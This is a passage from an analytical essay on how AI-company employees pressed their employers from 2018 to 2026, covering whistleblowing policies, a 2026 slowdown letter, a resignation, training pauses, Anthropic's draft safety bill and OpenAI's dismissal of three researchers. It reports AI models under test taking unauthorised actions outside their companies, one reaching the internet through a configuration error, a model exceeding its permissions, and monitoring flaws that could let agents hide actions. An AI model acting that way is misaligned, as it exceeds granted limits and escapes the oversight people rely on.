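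OpenAI wrote to its former employees the following day. It promised not to cancel their vested equity and released them from the ban on criticism, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. It also removed the ban from its standard paperwork. NBC Los Angeles carried the company's statement that it was "incredibly sorry" to be making the change only then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered a majority of past employees, so some remained bound.

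OpenAI gave up very little when it dropped the policy. By its own account, it had never used the power to cancel vested shares, and it could hardly defend the threat in public once people had read it. That week it was also trying to contain a second scandal, over a ChatGPT voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's. Employees helped by leaking and questioning their managers, but people had been signing these agreements quietly until then, and without Vox's reporting the policy might have lasted for years.

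The reversal seems to have held. In 2025, twelve former employees criticised OpenAI in court, and one of them still had a large part of his savings in its shares. In 2026, Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson published their reasons for leaving. But former employees must still keep the company's trade secrets, which makes it harder for them to prove a claim that OpenAI is reckless.

### The right to warn

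Less than two weeks later, on 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Six, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

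The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they feared from AI were still legal. They made four requests of the companies:

- Do not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding equity that people have already earned.
- Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
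- Let current and former employees raise concerns with the public too, provided that they protect trade secrets.
- Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Some readers thought the campaign offered too little evidence. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had given the press only one specific complaint. He said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Confidentiality agreements may well have prevented the signatories from saying more, but outsiders still had to take the seriousness of the problem on trust.

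OpenAI has gone furthest towards meeting the requests. Before the letter appeared, it had opened an anonymous reporting line in April and conceded most of the first request in May. In October 2024 it became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, and it replaced the three-page original with a 13-page version in January 2026.

Under its new Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) lets employees report worries about AI safety anonymously, even if nobody has broken a law or a company rule. OpenAI says it cannot trace the sender. The compliance team reviews the report and can pass it to senior leaders or a board safety committee. Employees may also report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they act in good faith.

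That covers much of the second request, although no independent expert organisation receives the reports. The policy meets less of the third and fourth requests. It protects outside reports to public authorities, but classes leaks of confidential information to the media as misconduct. OpenAI acknowledges that the law in the European Union may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example when an employee has already reported a danger and nobody has acted. This is close to the letter's fourth request, but OpenAI presents it as a legal requirement and does not extend it to staff elsewhere.

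The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, had reviewed the old policy and sent OpenAI its criticisms. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the revision significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. It still could not tell whether employees could enforce the promise against retaliation in court, and it found no way for them to appeal if the company dismissed their concern.

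The other companies have done less. Anthropic published a policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no whistleblowing policy. They may have internal policies, but prospective employees and outsiders cannot read them. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one company responded to AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, but AIWI declined to name the company.

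The letter probably deserves only part of the credit for these changes. OpenAI published its first policy a few months after insiders complained that its secrecy agreements seemed to require them to get permission before speaking to regulators, which the company denied. California passed a law in September 2025 that protects whistleblowers at frontier AI companies, and OpenAI's revised policy names it. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving any criticism. Still, some of the letter's signers had also helped make secrecy at AI companies a public issue, and legislators might have taken less interest without them.

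### OpenAI's restructuring

By early 2025, OpenAI had spent months on a plan to free its business from its non-profit's control. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was suing the company over its departure from its original mission.

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the judge in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company to consider a brief supporting his case. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that most of them had worked on AI safety or policy. Four had also signed the right-to-warn letter by name, so the same small group was behind much of the public pressure on OpenAI.

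Todor Markov, a former researcher, made the harshest accusations. He called Altman a person of low integrity who had lied to employees about what he knew of the exit contracts. Markov thought OpenAI had used its charter, which commits it to safety and to avoiding a reckless race, as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. He worked for Anthropic by then, so he had a competing loyalty. But he also told Goldman that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares. OpenAI replied that its non-profit would remain in place.

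On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control and that the commercial arm would become a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh its mission against its shareholders' interests. Altman told employees that the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, as Fortune (2025) reported.

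The attorneys general could enforce the non-profit's legal obligations, which the former employees could not. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* carried a statement in October 2025 in which Delaware's governor described the state's review as nearly a year of engagement with the company. The review therefore probably began before the former employees filed their brief, so they probably did not prompt it. They may have strengthened the officials' case, as may a separate group of former employees who appealed to the authorities directly.

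The concession was also smaller than the May announcement suggested. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, argued that the existing structure obliged OpenAI to put its mission above commercial interests and that the revised plan would not do so by default. It also said OpenAI had reportedly not decided whether the non-profit's board could dismiss the new company's directors. In October both attorneys general said they would not oppose the final version, having obtained some conditions, including advance notice to Delaware of significant changes in governance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) said the outcome made it easier for OpenAI to profit from its technology while remaining "technically" under the non-profit's control.

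### Two retreats in February 2026

While employees were winning these partial concessions, the companies were also removing safeguards they had adopted voluntarily. OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team, whose leader said its work was coming to an end. That is possible, but a company's mission needs attention for as long as the company exists, and OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team less than two years earlier.

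Anthropic made a more important retreat. A new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped its pledge to pause development of its models if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

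The reasoning is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But this makes the promise least useful in a close race, when it matters most because a company will be tempted to release a model before it is ready.

Anthropic defied the Pentagon that same month, at considerable cost. It was evidently willing to lose business over a principle, but not to fall behind its competitors in developing AI.

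### Which demands succeed

The table sets out the disputes in which employees or former employees pressed a company to change course.

| Dispute | What they wanted | What the company did | Did it last? | Who else mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Maven, 2018 | Cancellation, and no warfare technology ever | Let the contract lapse and renounced AI weapons | Until 2025 at most | Outside AI researchers |
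| Google and Nimbus, 2024 | An end to the contract | Dismissed more than two dozen protesters | No concession | Google's customer, Israel |
| OpenAI's exit contracts, 2024 | Freedom to criticise without losing shares | Released most former staff | Apparently yes | The press |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Four protections for people who raise concerns | OpenAI adopted some, and other companies fewer | Yes, and OpenAI has expanded them | California's legislature |
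| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Non-profit control | Kept it in a weaker form | So far | Two attorneys general |
| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | Stricter limits, or no deal | Apologised and reopened the terms | Unclear, as most terms are secret | Customers |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | No classified military work | Signed | No concession | The Pentagon |

Companies seem to yield more readily when a demand is narrow, costs little to meet, and would be embarrassing to refuse. The demand to change OpenAI's exit contracts met all three conditions, and OpenAI gave way in six days. But Google signed its 2026 contract even though the deal was also fairly narrow, probably brought in little money by Google's standards, and embarrassed the company in front of its own researchers. And OpenAI partly backed down on its corporate structure, though that demand was neither narrow nor cheap to meet.

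A better predictor may be which powerful outsiders are involved and what they want. State officials could obstruct OpenAI's restructuring, and customers could leave ChatGPT. In Google's case, the most powerful outsider, the Pentagon, wanted the contract. Employees might therefore do well to start with demands that a regulator, a court or a large group of customers already has some reason to support.

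The table may understate employees' influence, because it includes only public fights. A manager who drops a project because she guesses her team would hate it leaves no record. Nolan writes that the Maven protest made Google wary of any defence work, so the protest may have kept several contracts from ever being proposed.

None of these disputes was about the pace of development, so they are not direct evidence that a demand to slow down would fail. There are good reasons, though, to expect that demand to be harder to win. A company can rewrite an exit contract without helping its competitors, whereas a pause harms it more the closer they are, and Anthropic abandoned its own pledge for roughly that reason. A slowdown would also need a powerful ally outside the companies, and in spring 2026 it was not obvious who that would be.

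## The 2026 slowdown letter, a public resignation and the companies' response

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government for the outside help that a slowdown would need. A researcher's resignation in September brought their worry to a far larger audience. Between August and October, the companies paused some training, shelved a model and gave outside evaluators more access, but mostly for reasons other than staff pressure. The training pauses were short and followed security incidents. Employees probably had more influence on what executives were willing to say about slowing down.

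### What the letter asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter published on 28 July, starts from AI companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. Its signatories argue that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say governments and companies might want to buy time, but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the means to slow everyone down together.

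They asked only that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to pause, and they did not say what the tools would be or when anyone should use them. One example might be a reliable way to check whether a rival is using its data centres to train a model it has promised not to train. Without something like that, a company that slowed down would have to trust its competitors to do the same.

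In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi called the 2026 letter the most important open letter in years and admired its drafting. The organisers avoided the words "pause" and "shutdown", separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, and did not spell out the worst dangers. An employee could therefore sign without believing that AI might kill everyone or that the time to slow down had come. This surely brought in more signatures, but it also makes it harder to tell what each signer believes.

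By 29 July, 76 signatories had added comments, and their views differed widely. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and thought people had to slow it down to survive. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, said in a separate statement that he did not know whether a deliberate slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. If the tools for a slowdown existed tomorrow, Gao would presumably want to use them at once, while Ball might not.

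They also differed over who should act. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Christian Ryan, a foreign national who works at Anthropic, thought American support was essential to the free world's liberty and everyone's prosperity. Some had main worries other than losing control of AI. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, pointed to tests in which AI agents found and exploited flaws in real software. Laura Weidinger, a scientist at Google, worried that a mindless race would leave no assurance that the technology served the public.

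### Who signed it

A copy of the website from 29 July listed 1,171 names, and Zvi counted 1,224 the same day. By 9 September Nolan put the number at more than 1,300.

The signatories included some of the most senior people in the industry. Dario Amodei signed, as did Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, along with Meta's chief scientist for AI and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. So did Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest in 2024, and Joshua Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team that OpenAI dissolved in February. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said he had signed with his real name, but the organisers decided it would be cooler to list him as roon.

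Andrew Trask counted the signatures on the evening of 28 July and compared them with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's and five times as likely as Google's. They may have been more worried, and they may also have felt safer because their chief executive had signed. The 90 per cent of Anthropic's staff who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree with the letter. Zvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, so many others may never have heard from them. xAI was the one large company conspicuously missing. A signature from an xAI employee would have been stronger evidence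 of willingness to take a risk than another from Anthropic.

### Whether the signatories were dissenting

The concerned employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were hardly defecting. Anthropic said that it supported the petition and that its own research on AI systems that improve themselves pointed to the same need. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that AI progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Both companies were endorsing a request made to somebody else, and in the statements that Zvi reproduced, neither offered to slow its own research.

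An Anthropic employee who signed the letter in July was not defying Amodei, who had already made stronger demands. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he called for mandatory testing for several dangers, including loss of control and automated research.

But a letter can be useful without being rebellious. Schulman said he signed because it helped establish common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. An OpenAI researcher who privately favoured a slowdown might have assumed that nobody at Google would cooperate, and she could now read the names of about 200 people there who might. Employees could also quote the letter when their leaders acted against it. Quoting it then would be better evidence of dissent than signing it, and Anthropic's draft bill gave its staff an early occasion to do so.

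### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. Nolan gives the day as Monday, but Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* and a Greek summary of The Wall Street Journal's report both give Tuesday. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematics graduate, had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for a total of three years. He had moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety.

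"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake for civilisation, and that people at Anthropic understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would behave responsibly. He also said that many executives and senior researchers chose moderate words for the press but admitted their fear in private.

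According to Reporter.gr's Greek summary, *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down together. He feared that, on the current path, the situation could be out of control by the end of 2027.

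He criticised a strategy that Anthropic openly defends and described fears that colleagues had expressed in private. He did not accuse either company of breaking a law or hiding a test result, so he was not a whistleblower in the usual sense. Outsiders can judge the strategy for themselves, but they had only his word for his colleagues' fears until two people who still worked at Anthropic supported him within hours.

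Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct. The press mostly quoted his estimate of the chance of human extinction, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported his admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. Hubinger's estimate was not unusual. Machine-learning researchers in a 2022 survey typically put the chance of disaster from losing control of AI at 10 per cent (Nolan).

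Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He also claimed that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the people with the most power to slow development are also the most worried about it, yet they have continued.

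Neither man asked Anthropic to stop in the passages that Nolan quotes. Coxon came closer when he ended his full thread, translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, by asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down or use the moment to demand different conditions. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, which he thought the summer's security incidents had made easier to reach. He was less hopeful about averting a global race, which he said might require a sacrifice as great as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

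Some employees who later spoke anonymously to Axios wanted all new training halted. Their appeals are hard to date, so they are hard to connect with any particular company decision.

The effect was easier to see in Washington. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the warning had "jolted awake" some members of Congress. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were already working on the safety bill that her sources thought had the best chance of passing before 2027, though Coxon may have made their colleagues more willing to listen.

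### What the companies did next

The table sets the main steps beside what employees had asked for.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Stated reason | Had staff asked for it? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training | Announced 18 August | Security incidents | The July letter asked only for tools | Fear of regulation |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training | Announced 31 August | Security incidents | As above | Its coming stock-market listing |
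| Amodei's essay on pacing | 12 September | AI agents could soon be beyond control | Yes, in broad terms | His own earlier views |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | Late September to 1 October | A model reached the internet | Coxon wanted a slowdown across the industry | Embarrassment over repeated incidents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | The model exceeded its permissions in tests | No known demand about this model | Risk of another incident |
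| White House accord | 29 September | Better self-policing | Only loosely | The administration's own aims |
| METR gains access to Anthropic | 15 October | Public accountability | Only loosely | The accord, and the need to be believed |

#### The pauses

During the summer, AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions outside the companies. OpenAI told Axios in August that for two weeks it had stopped the reinforcement learning training that prepares its latest models for release. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

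Nolan writes that the two companies acted partly in response to the mounting concern that had produced the July letter, but also that they paused to investigate the incidents. The concern may have played a part, but the dates suggest that the incidents were the main cause. According to Zvi, Sam Altman had said in a podcast by 29 July, one day after the letter came out, that OpenAI had partly halted to deal with its models' behaviour, so he could hardly have been responding to the letter.

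The August pause ended before Coxon resigned. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, the best it had released. The pause may have satisfied employees who wanted time to fix particular safeguards, but it gave those who wanted AI to advance more slowly a couple of weeks at most.

OpenAI's second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments to find weak points. The agents found several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September,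 so the pause lasted 11 days at most.

OpenAI had said it would restart only once it was confident it had better safeguards. It says it kept that promise, but outsiders have less evidence. On 22 October METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research published a review carried out earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but they had not verified the repairs.

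Shelving the model is arguably the costliest of these steps, because a company earns nothing from a model it doesn't release. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. Safety staff may well have run those tests or argued over the results. If so, they influenced the company by doing their jobs, and a count of letters and resignations would miss that influence.

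Meanwhile, the US government had shown that it could force a pause. In June it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, longer than either of OpenAI's pauses. The cases are not quite comparable, because Anthropic's models were already in use, but the suspension gave every company a reason to look careful before an official intervened.

#### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

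Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to that of staff. He also proposed that companies, and then countries, coordinate the pace of progress. Anthropic committed only to accepting embedded evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

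The essay's title echoes the July letter, which Amodei had signed, and reports of Coxon's resignation already noted that Amodei and other Anthropic executives had called for the industry to slow down. There is little sign that Coxon changed Amodei's mind, though given the essay's date, Coxon may have affected its timing or how blunt it was.

President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as the work of "negative forces". At the end of September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which the companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The July signatories had wanted the government's help with an international means of slowing AI down, but the accord mainly commits each company to checking itself more carefully. Reuters described the companies as promoting external evaluators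 as a way to advance safely "without slowing" development (*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, carried by NDTV).

#### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Of the companies' promises, this one has the best evidence of being kept. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that six METR staff had begun work with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

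Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators are more restricted. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, can investigate only a limited subject and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards.

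Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic apparently became more flexible as the talks went on. The companies still choose their evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence.

The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came three weeks later. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the process that had alarmed the July signatories. METR said it could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster.

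That is a respectable reason, particularly for anyone who wants AI to advance more slowly. But readers now have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. This is an improvement if METR is independent and competent, but outsiders still can't check the conclusion themselves.

METR had also proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately. An employee could then tell a qualified outsider about her concerns without resigning or briefing a journalist. This would have been especially welcome in the month that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The review at OpenAI that METR and Redwood published in October was a pilot from before Altman's promise, so it does not show that he kept it.

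### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing congressional offices the draft federal AI safety bill that Wiblin wanted its employees to oppose. In July the company had supported a letter about slowing AI, and in September its chief executive had called for a slowdown. The draft showed what the company was willing to have Congress impose on it.

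A model could be stopped only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that killed or badly hurt over 50 people or did over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model that helped a government spy on its citizens would apparently not qualify.

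Only the Commerce Department could seek the court order that Wiblin described, and no other agency could suspend a model on its own authority. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The companies could pay them if the fee did not depend on the findings. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* noted that developers would also have to publish safety plans and keep protections for whistleblowers. In exchange, the bill would override state rules, including those on incident reporting.

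#### Who objected

Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects objections to the draft, many of them from people who usually want more regulation of AI. Nathan Calvin was angriest that the draft would take away the power of states and their courts to suspend a dangerous model, while setting a very high bar for the federal government to use its own. The judge would have to consider the harm a suspension did to the developer, but would not be instructed to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Calvin concluded that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does.

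Alex Bores, a New York politician who wants stricter AI laws, complained that the draft closely followed a framework Anthropic had published in June, before the summer's incidents and Coxon's warning. Anthropic had said then that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Bores thought the draft broke this rule because it was weaker.

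Charlie Bullock partly defended the bill, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. He thought it was better than its main rival, the FRONTIER Act, on evaluators' access to information, but weaker on the government's power to write detailed rules and to shut a model down in an emergency. Those powers, however, are also the ones that a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse. Even he was surprised that evaluators would not need a licence, since they might then compete to offer the least bothersome audit.

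Anthropic's fear of abuse is plausible, since the administration had banned it from Pentagon work in February and forced it to suspend its models in June. Kelsey Piper drew the less flattering conclusion that Anthropic was terrified of any executive power to make it stop quickly, despite admitting that its work was extremely dangerous. Either fear of a hostile president or a desire to protect profits would lead a company to want a judge to decide, so we can't tell from this clause alone which motive mattered more.

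*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reported that Scott Wiener, a California state senator, also objected to the bill because he thought it did too little for public safety. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, objected that it could burden much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. His worry is hard to reconcile with the June framework, which would cover only developers of very large models that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

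#### What Anthropic agreed to change

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on 18 October. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him at length. Cimino said that the draft put the June framework into legislative language because policymakers had wanted to see it in that form, and that the damage thresholds came from existing California law. He argued that the draft did respond to the summer's events, since it would let a court halt a model that a company was using only internally and would require companies to report a model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems.

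His clearest concession was on state law, where he would leave states a role in evaluator standards and kill switches, though Wiblin thought this too small. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds. The company was working on stricter incident reporting and on ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. He promised only more discussion of the power to block models, but accepted that the bar for using that power must not be so high that nobody ever used it.

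Zvi welcomed the provision on internal use and rejected most of the rest. Cimino had compared the blocking power with emergency action over workplace hazards, and Zvi replied that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. The bill was still an early private draft when Baker Botts described it on 5 November, so most of the changes Anthropic had promised had not yet been made.

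The draft also contained nothing on pacing. Cimino said that some of the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy, and that in the coming months it would explore how government could adjust the industry's speed. This does not contradict the July letter, whose signatories had said that the tools for this did not exist. But Anthropic was asking Congress for other measures nearly three months after 546 of its employees had asked for work on those tools to begin.

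Zvi had rushed out his first article partly so that Anthropic's employees could look into the bill and ask questions. Any employees who asked questions inside the company would have left no public record. They may have influenced Cimino's reply, but there was enough outside criticism to explain it without them.

### How much credit the staff deserve

OpenAI would very probably still have paused after its agents attacked another company, and again when a model reached the internet, even if nobody had written the July letter and Coxon had changed jobs quietly. It is much harder to believe that the letter and the resignation would have led either OpenAI or Anthropic to stop training in a summer without incidents. The letter did not ask them to stop, and Anthropic had abandoned its own pledge to pause only five months earlier.

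Employees more plausibly deserve some credit for Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators. Coxon's warning and his colleagues' replies damaged the company's reputation for being careful, and inviting inspectors in is a natural way to repair it. But Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year, so it was extending an existing arrangement. A fair guess is that employees led the company to make the commitment sooner and go somewhat further than it otherwise would have.

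The causes also strengthened each other. Marks cited the incidents as evidence that researchers could not control their models, and lawmakers took the incidents more seriously because people like him explained them. A security failure gives worried employees an opportunity they can't create themselves, but it may be brief, as OpenAI's rapid return to training suggests.

The companies' stock-market plans could have either encouraged or discouraged a pause. A company about to sell shares wants to avoid another scandal, which favours a short pause and a visible inspector. It also needs to convince investors that its models will keep improving, which counts against a long pause. The companies' choices fit these incentives fairly well, but a company that sincerely wanted better safeguards and feared its rivals might have made the same choices.

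Internal records from August could show whether managers discussed the letter when they decided to stop training. If evaluators get the private interviews that METR proposed, they could ask the people who were present for the decision.

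## Dismissal, secrecy contracts and whistleblower law

Employees of AI companies often criticise their employers in public and keep their jobs. But if an American company dismisses an employee for such criticism, the law offers her little help unless she was reporting a breach of some rule. Even where a law covers her, she has to show why the company dismissed her, and the company can usually point to another reason. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, outsiders could not easily tell why, because the two sides gave incompatible accounts.

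### The October dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak worked on safety, and Balesni and Wang worked on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. All three had recently expressed alarm publicly. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces a post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

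One of their main concerns was keeping AI models' reasoning visible. Many models work through a problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak co-led a 2025 paper that urged companies to preserve this visibility. A model that reasoned more internally might be more capable, but people would find it harder to notice if it was planning something harmful.

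In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, proposed that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted the proposal in an internal OpenAI channel, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Greenblatt also worked on that investigation. Balesni and Korbak therefore both had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt, whom OpenAI later suspected of leaking.

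The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the leak inquiry in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, carried by Hindustan Times. On 1 September, The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Later that month, OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

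Each of them reports a different explanation. Korbak says a manager told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

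OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes their statement, which also denies that the company has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

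Some of OpenAI's statements make its case look weaker. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email, which undermines most of the explanation Wang says she received. The spokeswoman also said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Wiblin thinks the differing explanations made the stated reasons look like pretexts. Astral Codex Ten says the accusations now seem false, and that OpenAI most likely dismissed some people close to the leak to make a point.

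I think that goes further than the evidence allows. OpenAI may have found something it hasn't disclosed, and Zvi, who is generally sympathetic to the researchers, accepts that an employer can have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss former staff. Korbak says deleting messages is a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, so it is poor evidence of guilt, but the missing messages might have cleared him.

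The dismissals could also have been a mistake made by frightened people. After the Journal's report, Balesni said that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Or the company may have found a real but minor breach and punished it harshly because the people involved were troublesome. A useful test would be how OpenAI treated other staff who had sent outsiders disappearing messages. The company probably knows whether anyone else did, because its investigators questioned other people too.

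#### The effect on colleagues and Congress

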